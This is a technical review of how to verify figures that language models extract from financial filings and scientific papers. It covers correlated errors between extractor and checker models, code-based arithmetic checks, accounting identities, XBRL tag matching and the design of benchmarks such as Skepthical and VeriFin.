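Two extractors from different developers can return the same wrong figure if the document was converted to text incorrectly. Suppose an operator asks both for 2024 revenue, and both correctly read 4,812 from the converted text. A blind check passes the figure because the answers match, and an open check passes it because the converted text supports it. A check of the sum also passes because the product and service figures still add up to the total.

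Suppose converting pages to text corrupts 10 of every 1,000 figures, and each of the two models independently misreads 4% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on about 50 figures, and both are wrong on about 12 of them, including the 10 corrupted in conversion. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.19, even though the models share no weakness. Changing either model can't remove those 10 errors. If the checker instead read an image of the page and independently misread 4% of all figures, both models would be wrong on about 2.

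To find the cause of matching errors, an operator can compare each one in a hand-checked sample with the original page and the converted text. If the text differs from the page, the operator can improve the conversion or supply the checker's input by a separate route. If the page can be read two ways, as with the two rows for "other assets" in the financial experiments, the prompt needs a rule for choosing between them. If a label on the page is misleading, such as "thousands" above figures in millions, the models need evidence from elsewhere in the report. Only the remaining errors suggest that the models misread in the same way.

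Varying the prompt can also help. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that reads each document under two prompts. The first asks for the value of a given field, which pushes the model to supply one even when the document has none. The second asks what values the document contains. A value that appears only under the first prompt is suspect, and repeating either prompt would not reveal this.

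Some shared errors can be detected without a reference standard. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite and counted the cases in which two models accepted both. For the revenue figure, an operator could ask each model separately whether 2025 revenue was 4,812 and whether it was 4,537. If both models say yes to both, they share at least one error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the set of claims. The test would miss the error caused by the missing heading, because both models' wrong answers would be consistent.

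### When a weaker but different checker is worth more

A checker on another base model may read less accurately than the extractor's own model. Whether it is still the better choice depends on both its error rate and its error correlation with the extractor. When the two agents have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the formula for joint errors becomes

e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

The table below applies it to a blind check of 1,000 figures, 50 of which the extractor got wrong. The table uses the correlations from the product-description panel and assumes that the two answers match whenever both agents are wrong.

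| Checker | Checker's error rate | φ | Extractor's errors caught | Right figures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompt | 5% | 0.53 | 22 | 22 |
| Different family | 5% | 0.34 | 31 | 31 |
| Different family | 8% | 0.34 | 26 | 56 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.34 | 23 | 73 |
| Different family | 15% | 0.34 | 16 | 116 |

Here the different checker can be wrong about twice as often as the similar one and still catch as many errors. But it then flags more than three times as many correct figures, so someone has to review more flagged figures to find the same number of errors. With the smaller gap between families that Gorbett and colleagues found with their first classifier, the different checker matches the similar one at an error rate of about 8%, and with Kohli's gap, at about 6%. A weaker checker is therefore a good choice only when it is slightly weaker, or when its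 errors are unusually different from the extractor's.

Reducing the correlation between two agents' errors helps more when the agents are accurate. With their first classifier, Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With the second classifier, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. They concluded that the benefit of changing families is largely illusory. But the models' error rates were around 20%, and at that rate chance accounts for about half of the joint errors. At an error rate of 5%, correlation accounts for more than four-fifths of them, and lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter. This estimate assumes that accurate models can still differ that much, but the leaderboard results suggest that they often don't.

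How the system handles disagreements also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models can outvote the strongest one, which can't happen if the system only sends disputed figures to a person.

Before labelling any figures, an operator can look for a pair of models that may share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately, after adjusting for length and choice of characters. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain was modest, and the tests used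 exam-style questions rather than documents.

Testing candidates directly on known errors from the operator's own documents, as suggested for same-model checkers, is more reliable. At the correlations in the table, two equally accurate candidates would repeat about 28 and 19 of 50 errors. Chance could produce or hide a gap of that size, so it would be safer to test on a few hundred errors.

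## Checking figures with code

Code can catch some errors that two language models would share, because a program that adds up a column gets the same total whichever model supplied the numbers. But models still decide which numbers the program receives. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested Skepthical, a system that combines language models with code to review scientific papers. The system looks for mistakes in the papers themselves rather than in figures extracted from them, but the same test catches a wrong total in either case. Skepthical found about as many numerical errors as a single call to a strong model that ran no code.

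### One percentage through the numerics module

Skepthical has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. Imagine that it receives an astronomy paper with the sentence "Of the 240 galaxies in the sample, 84 (53%) have a central bar." The correct share is 35%, and the authors have swapped the digits. The numerics module should handle the sentence like this:

1. Two extractors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read the paper separately and list numerical statements to test. For each statement, they copy the number and a passage of at least eight consecutive words that contains it. They also choose one of eleven kinds of check, such as a table total, a ratio, a repeated value or a percentage of a stated quantity. Here both should return 53 and choose the last of these.
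2. A program compares the two lists. It keeps a statement only if the passage, the number and the kind of check all match.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the passage and the kind of check, but not the number, and reports which number it reads there. If it also reads 53, the statement moves on.
4. A fixed Python function divides 84 by 240, gets 35% and flags the 53%. A rule sets the severity according to the kind of check and the size of the gap.
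5. GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper again, with the results of the code, and looks for errors that the earlier steps missed. In particular, it looks for quantities that have different values in distant parts of the paper. A finding counts only if its supporting quotation appears in the paper, and the report labels it as not mechanically verified.

Comparing the lists removes numbers that only one extractor misread or invented. It also exposes a silent correction by one extractor, such as changing the paper's mistaken 53 to 35, because the other extractor's 53 would not match. The blind re-reading in step 3 can catch a misreading that both extractors share. However, GPT-4.1 is given only the passage, so it can't detect errors in how the extractors copied it or a correction they missed elsewhere in the paper. The Python function tests only the arithmetic, so it would pass a correct percentage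 of the wrong sample.

Because the matching is strict, the code never tests a statement that one extractor misses. The statement goes onto a separate list of unverified items instead. The same could happen if the extractors choose different kinds of check for the same number. A person should review that list, because it can contain real errors.

### Planted errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and had a language model plant errors in three others. Each altered copy contained one numerical error, along with errors of other kinds, which gave 45 numerical errors per field. A third of these were subtle, a third clear and a third blatant:

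- A subtle error changed the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body.
- A clear error changed a computing time from 4 to 6 minutes, although the same sentence described a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours.
- A blatant error divided a set of models into 40% that were physically impossible and a "remaining" 75% that were possible.

A panel of three language models decided whether each review had found each error. For one paper, one of the researchers made the same 132 decisions without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127.

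The table compares Skepthical with single calls to two models and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run Python. The full instructions combine the prompts of Skepthical's agents into almost 6,000 words. The short instructions use 471 words to list the kinds of error to look for. The ranges are 95% intervals, and those for the short instructions are similar in size.

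| System | Numerical errors found, astrophysics | Numerical errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80.0% ± 11 | 91.1% ± 6.7 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 79.5% ± 12 | 91.1% ± 7.8 | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 79.1% ± 12 | 84.4% ± 11 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 91.1% ± 7.8 | 86.7% ± 14 | 3.5% | 6.8% |
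| GPT-5.5, short instructions | 88.9% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short instructions | 86.7% | 79.5% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| Claude Code, short instructions | 88.9% | 91.1% | 16.7% | 12.0% |

The false-flag rate is the share of all complaints about the clean copies that the judges found clearly wrong, so it is not a false rejection rate. It also covers whole reviews, and about half of the false flags concerned mathematics, so Skepthical's low rate can't be attributed to the numerics module.

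Dividing the work among specialist agents, as Skepthical does, gave no measurable advantage in finding numerical errors. Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with the full instructions found almost the same share of these errors in both fields. GPT-5.5 with the short instructions found more, but also raised many more false flags. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single GPT-5.5 call with the full instructions averaged $0.55 and about 2 minutes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because Skepthical also uses several models from three developers, some older than GPT-5.5.

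Zubeldia and colleagues argue that Skepthical's 80% is worth more than the same score from a single call because it comes from calculations that anyone can repeat. But their breakdown shows that the numerics report contained only 27 of the 36 errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics, with the other nine elsewhere in the review. The 27 also include anything that GPT-5.5 found in step 5, so code exposed at most 60% of the 45 planted errors. The errors that the module missed were in statements it never selected for a check, so improving the selection would help more than improving the arithmetic.

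Running code may help. With the full instructions, Claude Code found 12 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than a single call to the same model, and about 2 points more of the machine learning errors. With the short instructions, the gains were about 2 points in astrophysics and 12 in machine learning. The four gains average about 7 points, or three of 45 errors. The 12-point gain in astrophysics is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested 40 differences in that field without correcting for the number of tests.

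Some of this gain may come from working in several steps rather than from the code. With the full instructions, Claude Code found 41 numerical errors in astrophysics, each in a different copy, but wrote only 21 multi-line scripts. It must therefore have found at least 20 errors without such a script, although shorter commands may have done some of the arithmetic. With only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no scripts and found 42% of the numerical errors, while a single call with the same request found 56%. An operator who wants the code to run should build it into the process, as Skepthical does, or give explicit instructions.

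Combining the two systems looks more promising than choosing between them. Skepthical missed nine of the 45 astrophysics errors and Claude Code missed four. The published correlation between their results, 0.04, implies that they had only one miss in common, so together they found 44. With so few misses, the correlation could easily be higher on other papers. A reviewer would also have to deal with both systems' false flags.

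### Figures that add up and are still wrong

Most of Skepthical's checks compare numbers within one paper, which catches errors that break a relation between them. If an extractor takes the imaginary company's total from the 2024 column but its product and service revenue from the 2025 column, the two revenue figures won't add up to the total. They still will if every figure comes from the 2024 column or is in the same wrong unit, so the check misses the error. The calculator agent in the financial experiments could not detect such errors either.

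A single figure may have no relation to test. Nandula gives an example from a Bank of America filing. The model was asked for the net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025, and the correct answer was 3,145 (in millions of dollars). The model quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but returned −2,874 from another column. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the column heading and the statement of units and test how they relate to the chosen figure. A program could then compare the heading with the requested period.

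Other checks use information from outside the document. The table compares accounting identities, physical limits from a database of solar cells, and matching against XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies file with their reports.

| | Accounting identities | Physical limits | Matching against XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misread digit | Caught if it breaks a tested sum | Caught if it changes the calculated efficiency enough | Caught |
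| All values from the wrong year or device | Missed | Missed | Caught if the program looks up the right year |
| All values in the wrong unit | Missed | Usually caught | Caught |
| Correct values that may fail | Totals with some components missing | Averages over several devices | Figures with a faulty tag |

### Accounting identities

*FinVerBench* tested a rule-based checker that applies 15 accounting identities, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. The test used the financial statements of 43 large US companies, including copies with one altered figure. The checker raised no false alarms but detected only 52.8% of the errors. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years.

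Whether the program caught an error depended on which figure was wrong and hardly at all on the size of the error. If a relation it tested included the figure, the program caught even a 0.5% change. This requires a tight tolerance. Allowing a 5% difference reduced detection to 21.5%.

With more relations, 30 in all, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. One added relation compared capital spending with total cash from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. Of these components, the data contained only capital spending, so correct statements failed the check.

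Language models also flagged correct statements because the listed items did not add up to the total. When 14 models checked the statements with the same prompt, nine flagged at least 95% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that current assets were $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the simplified statement left out other current assets. An operator can avoid such false alarms by testing a total only when the extractor has returned all its components.

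Even a correct balance sheet can fail the check that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Tesla reports redeemable equity separately from ordinary equity, and leaving out the redeemable part makes the check fail by 0.2%, according to the documentation in Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline*. The source document can also contain an inconsistency. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar relations for invoices, bank balances and payslips, and recommends separating inconsistencies in the source from those that the reading system introduced. A person or second agent should therefore look at the page again before changing a figure that fails.

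### Physical limits

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, describe a system that extracts measurements of solar cells made from perovskites, a class of crystals. Four of the measurements must satisfy a physical relation. Under standard sunlight, it is

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) / 100

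where the fill factor compares a cell's maximum power with the product of its maximum current and voltage. A cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80% has an efficiency of 21.1%. If the extractor takes the voltage from a neighbouring cell with 1.14 volts, the formula gives 21.9%. The system discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would reject this one.

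This check catches many of the mix-ups between experiments that were hard to detect in the PET records. It misses an entry in which all four numbers come from the neighbouring cell, and it can't show whether the listed materials belong to the same cell as the numbers. The system also excludes voltages of 1.56 volts or more and efficiencies of 27.5% or more, mainly to keep out other types of solar cell. These limits would also exclude genuine results that high, so someone has to update them as the technology improves.

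A separate step searches the paper for each number and removes any it can't find. The search is flexible about format and accepts an extracted 21.3% if the paper contains "21%", so an invented decimal could pass.

Of the entries that people had collected for an older database, 82.2% satisfied the efficiency relation, compared with 99.6% of those from the language model. The system had already discarded the model's entries that failed this check, so the difference doesn't show that the model read the papers more accurately. Some of the human entries that failed may also have been copied correctly, because people often recorded averages over several cells, and the product of three averages need not equal the average efficiency. Shabih and colleagues measured the model's accuracy without these filters, so it is unknown how much the filters improved it.

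### Matching against tagged filings

An XBRL tag records what a figure measures, its period and its unit, so a program can use it to catch a figure from the wrong year. If the extractor returns 4,537 as an imaginary company's 2025 revenue, the program can look up the tag for revenue in 2025, find 4,812 and report a mismatch. The program should take the year from the question, not from the extractor's answer, or it may look up the same wrong year.

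Agentic FinSearch works in roughly this way. A model turns each claim into a record of the company, concept, period, unit and value, and a program compares the value with the filing. The program allows a difference of up to 0.01%, so the misread 4,872 would fail. The documented version covers only three relations, such as gross margin, and one filing each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) tests a broader system, in which a language model identifies the figures and formula needed to answer a question. The system then takes the values from the tags and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. A program checks whether the answer follows from them. The system abstains if it can't establish the values or the formula.

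VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in 18 tests across six models and three sets of questions. Of 600 answers from Qwen3-30B, about 230 were wrong. A language-model judge accepted 166 of the right answers and 87 of the wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones.

The 600 questions favour VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the same tagged relations that VeriFin can use for checking. The other two question sets, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, are a stronger test. VeriFin accepted no known wrong answers on those either, but it abstained on 18% to 51% of the questions, depending on the set and the model.

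VeriFin also rejected correct answers, in one case because it compared a correct figure for 2025 with the tags for 2026. These false rejections matter more when the extractor is accurate. GPT-5.5 made three errors on the 600 questions, and VeriFin rejected all three along with 37 correct answers, so a person reviewing the 40 rejections would find about 12 false alarms for each real error.

The tags themselves can be wrong. According to XBRL US (2025), SEC staff found a company that reported $78 million in the readable version of its filing but $78 in the tagged data. *Structured Digital Reporting*, from Britain's accounting regulator, the FRC, describes a similar error in earnings per share, where companies tag 45 pence as £45. A correct extraction would not match a wrong tag, so a mismatch by a factor of a thousand or a million is a reason to check the filing itself.

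Companies can also create custom tags when no standard one fits. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* report on these tags warns that they can make companies harder to compare. A program that searches only for standard tags may also miss figures reported under custom ones.

If a figure has a reliable tag, an operator can take the number from the tag and doesn't need an extractor. Comparing extracted figures with tags is then more useful for measuring errors. An operator could run the extractor and checker on tagged filings, count the errors the checker misses, and use the result as a first estimate for similar documents without tags, such as the accounts of unlisted companies.

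## How the tests were built and how far they can be compared

The tests below all add something to a first reading, such as a checking agent, a second extraction or a program. They differ in their tasks, their scoring and the baseline used for comparison.

| Test | Task | Are the items figures? | Models | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Kulkarni | Fields from SEC filings | Mostly | One of five models in every role | Open |
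| Molnár | Executives in S-1 statements | No | Qwen2.5 7B in both roles | Open |
| Tan and colleagues | Questions about company reports | Yes, after a calculation | Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo in both roles | Open |
| bin Javaid and colleagues | Experiments in chemistry papers | Mostly | GPT-5.6 Luna extracts, GPT-OSS-120B checks | Open |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Fields from knee-surgery papers | Partly | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both extract | Separate extractions |
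| Romanov and colleagues | Reporting criteria in organoid papers | No | Five different models | Separate answers, then a vote |
| Li and colleagues | Answers written from documents | The checked items are | Llama 3.1 8B in every role | Blind |
| Jin and colleagues | Questions about medical images | No | Six small models judge themselves and each other | Open, plus a blind retry |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Errors planted in scientific papers | In one of four categories | Several models from three developers | Blind rereading, then code |

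| Test | Reference standard | Compared with | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Kulkarni | Companies' tags and twelve annotators | Chain without a checker | F1 of 0.943 against 0.903 | $0.430 per filing against $0.187 |
| Molnár | Executives named anywhere in the filing | Same extractor alone | F1 changes of +0.014 and −0.006, both within chance | 2.7 to 3.8 times the tokens |
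| Tan and colleagues | Answers from the question sets | Analyst alone | Accuracy changes of −1.6 to +0.3 points | Two more calls per question |
| bin Javaid and colleagues | People's review of 112 records | Program with an answer key | Checker agreed with people on 85.7%, in a sample with many disputed records | $8.63 to extract from 1,026 papers; no usage charge for the checker |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Two students and a resident | No separate baseline | Both models fully right on 82% of fields | $3.22 for eight papers |
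| Romanov and colleagues | Two reviewers, where they agreed | One model run five times | 93.3% against 89.2% | Five runs either way |
| Li and colleagues | Judgments by a larger model | Untrained model | 74.9% of answers consistent with the documents, against 55.2% | Reinforcement learning |
| Jin and colleagues | Answers supplied with the images | Other models' wrong answers | Models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers | One more call per answer |
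| Zubeldia and colleagues | The planted errors | One GPT-5.5 call | 80.0% and 91.1% of numerical errors found, against 79.5% and 91.1% | $2.41 per paper against $0.55 |

The nine tests cannot be ranked by their results, which are a mix of F1 scores, agreement rates, detection rates and acceptance rates. Only Jin and colleagues varied both which model did the checking and whether it saw the first answer, but the items it checked were not figures.

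### How close a figure has to be

Kulkarni and Kulkarni accept any figure within 2% of the reference, which allows errors larger than rounding. Two of their fields are basic and diluted earnings per share, which at many companies differ by less than 2%, such as $2.53 and $2.50. An extractor that swapped the two for such a company would be marked correct on both.

The baseline program that bin Javaid and colleagues used is more lenient, because a figure's penalty reaches its maximum only at an error of 20%. If all eight figures in a record are 7% too high and the catalyst and solvent are right, the average penalty is 0.28, just under the limit of 0.30, and the record passes. Under the 2% rule, all eight figures would count as wrong.

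The error rate also depends on how incomplete answers are counted. In the knee-surgery test, Vivekanantha and colleagues graded a mean given without its range as partly right. GPT-5.2's error rate is 14.6% if such answers count as wrong and 6.5% if they count as right.

Blank fields can also inflate a score. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 with a human review of 536 papers. They gave full marks when both the model and the reference left a field empty. Both models scored about 98% on the name of a paper's documentation protocol, which is left empty when a paper uses none. In another field, the reference answer was "yes" for every paper, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

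### One wrong field or one wrong filing

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the checking loop on SEC filings had an F1 of 0.943, but 24.2% of the filings contained at least one error. If 1 − F1 approximates the error rate, there were 1.4 wrong fields out of 25 per filing overall, and an average of about six in the filings that had errors.

Which measure matters depends on the use. An analyst who needs one figure from each filing can use the error rate for that field, but a company that publishes complete records has to repair one filing in four.

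This clustering also makes the results less certain than the number of fields suggests. Sixty wrong fields from ten filings provide less evidence about a checker than sixty from sixty different filings, because one confusing layout may have caused six of the errors in the first group. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers rather than single errors when they calculate their intervals.

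### What the same budget could have bought

At Kulkarni and Kulkarni's stated prices, the money for one pass through the checking loop could instead pay for two complete runs of the extraction chain, with almost six cents left over to settle differences between them. They did not test that alternative.

Their results include some cheaper alternatives to the checking loop. Under the supervisor arrangement, retrying doubtful fields with a stronger model gave an F1 of 0.931 for $0.258 per filing, which was 70% of the loop's gain over the chain for 60% of the loop's price. Using a better extractor can also work better than adding a checker. Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.851 with the checking loop at $0.072 per filing, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.869 under a supervisor at $0.054. These dollar amounts are doubtful because they don't match the token counts, but the loop was probably still more expensive,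 since the two models had similar list prices and the loop used more tokens.

Few studies compared methods with equal budgets. Romanov and colleagues compared five runs of one model with one run of each of five models. Huang and colleagues compared a debate with a vote over the same number of responses, and Song compared two reviews by one model with one review by each of two models. Jin and colleagues compared nine ordinary checks with a repair method that needs about nine calls, but the ordinary checks hardly varied. None of these comparisons used extracted figures. Zubeldia and colleagues say they can't attribute their system's gains to its design alone because they did not run a group of models from one provider at the same cost.

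Studies should also report how many right answers a check made wrong. *ChemTriage* (2026) describes a system that judges plans for chemical syntheses before anyone carries them out. Of its 99 first verdicts, 37 went through additional verification. This corrected five of the 18 that were wrong and made four of the 19 that were right wrong, so nine verdicts changed but the total number of right verdicts rose only from 70 to 71. These counts are small, but at the same rates, a check of 1,000 figures of which 950 were right would correct about 14 and make about 200 wrong.

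### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors is an easy way to get many of them, and the evaluator knows where each one is. But the person or model that plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in four categories. With the full instructions, Skepthical, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors across all four categories, and a larger share of the clear and blatant ones. A test with only subtle errors would therefore have given the same systems lower scores. The researchers note that their mix of errors may not match the mix in real papers.

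A planted error can also be easier to catch than a natural one. If someone changes 4 minutes to 6 in a paper, the new number may conflict with the rest of the sentence. An extractor that mistakenly takes 2024 revenue from the neighbouring column returns a real figure from the document that fits its surroundings.

Evaluators could make planted errors more realistic by basing them on the kinds of mistakes the extractor makes. They could replace some correct figures with the value from the next column, others with a product subtotal, and others with the right digits in the wrong unit. Errors sorted by hand, like those from the SEC filings, would show how many of each kind to plant. This would still not test whether both agents get the same figures wrong, because the extractor may not make the planted mistake on that table.

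### When the reference standard is wrong

Romanov and colleagues found mistakes in their own reference standard while testing models on papers about calcium binding. The standard came from a table in a 2006 review by one of the researchers. It contained a wrong conversion factor between the two binding constants, a wrong temperature, and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. The mistakes were easy to spot because almost all the models disagreed with the reference in the same places. The researchers then scored the models against a corrected version.

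Correcting figures only where the models and the reference disagree misses any errors they share. Checking a random sample of the agreed figures would show how often such errors occur.

Cinar and colleagues suggest that when two models agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may be wrong. In their reference review, pairs of people had agreed on only 74% of entries before a third person settled the differences. But most of the fields were categories or descriptions, where even careful readers can differ.

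A faulty reference can make a checker appear to accept more errors than it does. Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong, and the reference is wrong on 10 of the others. The evaluation will count 60 errors. A perfect checker would reject the 50 real errors and accept the 10 correct figures miscounted as errors, so its measured false acceptance rate would be 10 out of 60, or 17%.

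### The wording of the checker's prompt

Two tests of the same model can give very different results because their prompts differ. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* using step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about images. They removed a necessary step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. A model then looked for the errors using one of three prompts.

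| Prompt | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three types of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also asks whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the errors raised the detection of missing steps by 48 points without adding false alarms. Asking specifically about missing premises caught a few more missing steps, but it also led the model to flag half of the sound explanations and miss more of the other errors. A missing step in an argument differs from a missing figure, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The closest equivalent for figures would be a prompt that names wrong periods, rows and units instead of asking "Is this figure right?"

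Park and colleagues point out that such a prompt helps only if its writer already suspects the type of error. This is less of a problem for companies that extract the same fields every quarter, because they can sort their past mistakes and put the common ones in the prompt.

The extractor's prompt also affects accuracy. Romanov and colleagues compared an expert's prompt with prompts the models wrote themselves, using eight of the calcium-binding papers. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% with the expert's prompt to 90.3% with its own, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 32.5 points. Averaged across models, accuracy fell most in identifying the measurement method, by 27.5 points. A weak extractor prompt can therefore inflate a checker's apparent gain.

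### Copying is no longer the main difficulty

Current models rarely miscopy numbers from clean tables. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, built a system that collects published results for machine-learning methods for networks of linked data. To test the copying step, he had six models extract results from ten papers. Excluding one dataset with inconsistent units, two models' values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. A single wrong value can disagree with those of the five other models, so the 30 differences may come from only about six mistakes. The differences involved experimental settings, variants of a method, and row or column assignments.

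The models disagreed far more about which rows to extract than about the values in them. One table had 26 relevant results. GLM-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller of two Gemma 4 models returned all 26. The larger Gemma 4, MiniMax-M3 and Llama 3.3 70B all skipped the same nine, probably because they misclassified those rows as side experiments. Every value the models returned was correct.

These last three models come from Google, MiniMax and Meta. If one of them had been the extractor and another the blind checker, their answers would have matched completely, even though both were missing a third of the table. Using the smaller Gemma model, from the same family as one of the three, as the checker would have revealed the gap.

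The same imbalance appeared in the full system. On ten hand-annotated papers, precision was 99.2% after Ritzert removed results already known to be incompatible, but recall was 63.9%. The main cause of the low recall was overly strict judgment of which results belonged on the leaderboard. A checker that reviewed only the returned figures could have raised precision by less than one percentage point, and it could not have recovered the more than one-third of wanted results that were missing.

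The test used LaTeX, the typesetting code many researchers write papers in. Unlike a scan, LaTeX gives a model the exact digits and the structure of the table. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, copied the values as well as the newer models did, so clean input probably explains part of the result. Graphs are still much harder to read, as shown by the low agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

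For clean tables, error rates from older models probably overstate the risk of a misread digit. They may be a better guide to the risk of taking a figure from the wrong year or row, which in the SEC filings was already more common than misreading a digit. Models can also select too much: Romanov and colleagues' models returned 1.9 to 3.6 unrequested entries for every expected one, depending on the model. These extra entries did not lower the models' accuracy scores, but someone would have to sort through them.

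Future tests should therefore include tables with several plausible rows and columns, and score the choice of row and column as well as the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) does something similar for papers written by AI research agents. A program takes each number in a paper and looks for the result file it came from. The number must match, and the surrounding entries must identify the right experiment. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 appears 24 times, and the best match is a configuration setting instead of the reported result. An equivalent test for financial filings would score the row label, period and unit together with the figure.

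### A decisive experiment

No published test on figures extracted from documents has yet separated the effect of the checker's base model from the effect of seeing the extractor's answer. An experiment could separate them by having two models of similar ability extract the same fields from the same filings. Each model would then check both sets of figures without being told which model had produced them.

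| Arm | Who does the second reading | Does the prompt include the extractor's figure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same model as the extractor | Yes |
| 2 | Same model as the extractor | No |
| 3 | The other model | Yes |
| 4 | The other model | No |
| 5 | Nobody; the extractor reasons for longer | Not applicable |
| 6 | Nobody; a stronger model extracts | Not applicable |

In the first four arms, the checker would return its own figure with the row label, period and unit, and a program would compare this with the extractor's answer. The prompts would differ only in whether they included that answer. Each model would be used as both extractor and checker, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for an effect of sharing a base model. All six arms would have the same budget per filing. If the extractor and checker use the same prompt, arm 2 also tests running the extractor twice.

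The filings used in a test should be newer than the models' training data, so that no model can recall a figure. Zubeldia and colleagues took this precaution with the papers in their test. The filings in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's study cover 2021 to 2024, and the tested models may have been trained on some of them.

The experiment should use natural errors, and it would need many filings. About 100 independent errors of one type are enough to estimate a false acceptance rate to within ten percentage points. If 5% of the figures are wrong and 18% of those errors come from using the wrong period, as in the SEC chain, finding 100 such errors would require about 11,000 figures. That is about 1,100 filings with ten financial metrics each, and more if the errors cluster in a few filings. The companies' own tags could supply many of the reference answers. People would check the remaining figures,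 every case in which both models disagree with a tag, and a random sample of the cases in which both agree with it.

The researchers should report each arm's false acceptance rate separately for wrong periods, wrong rows, wrong units, misread digits and invented values. They should also report the false rejection rate and the number of wanted figures that neither model returned. An overall rate alone could be the same for a checker that catches every misread digit but accepts every figure from the wrong year and for one that does the reverse.
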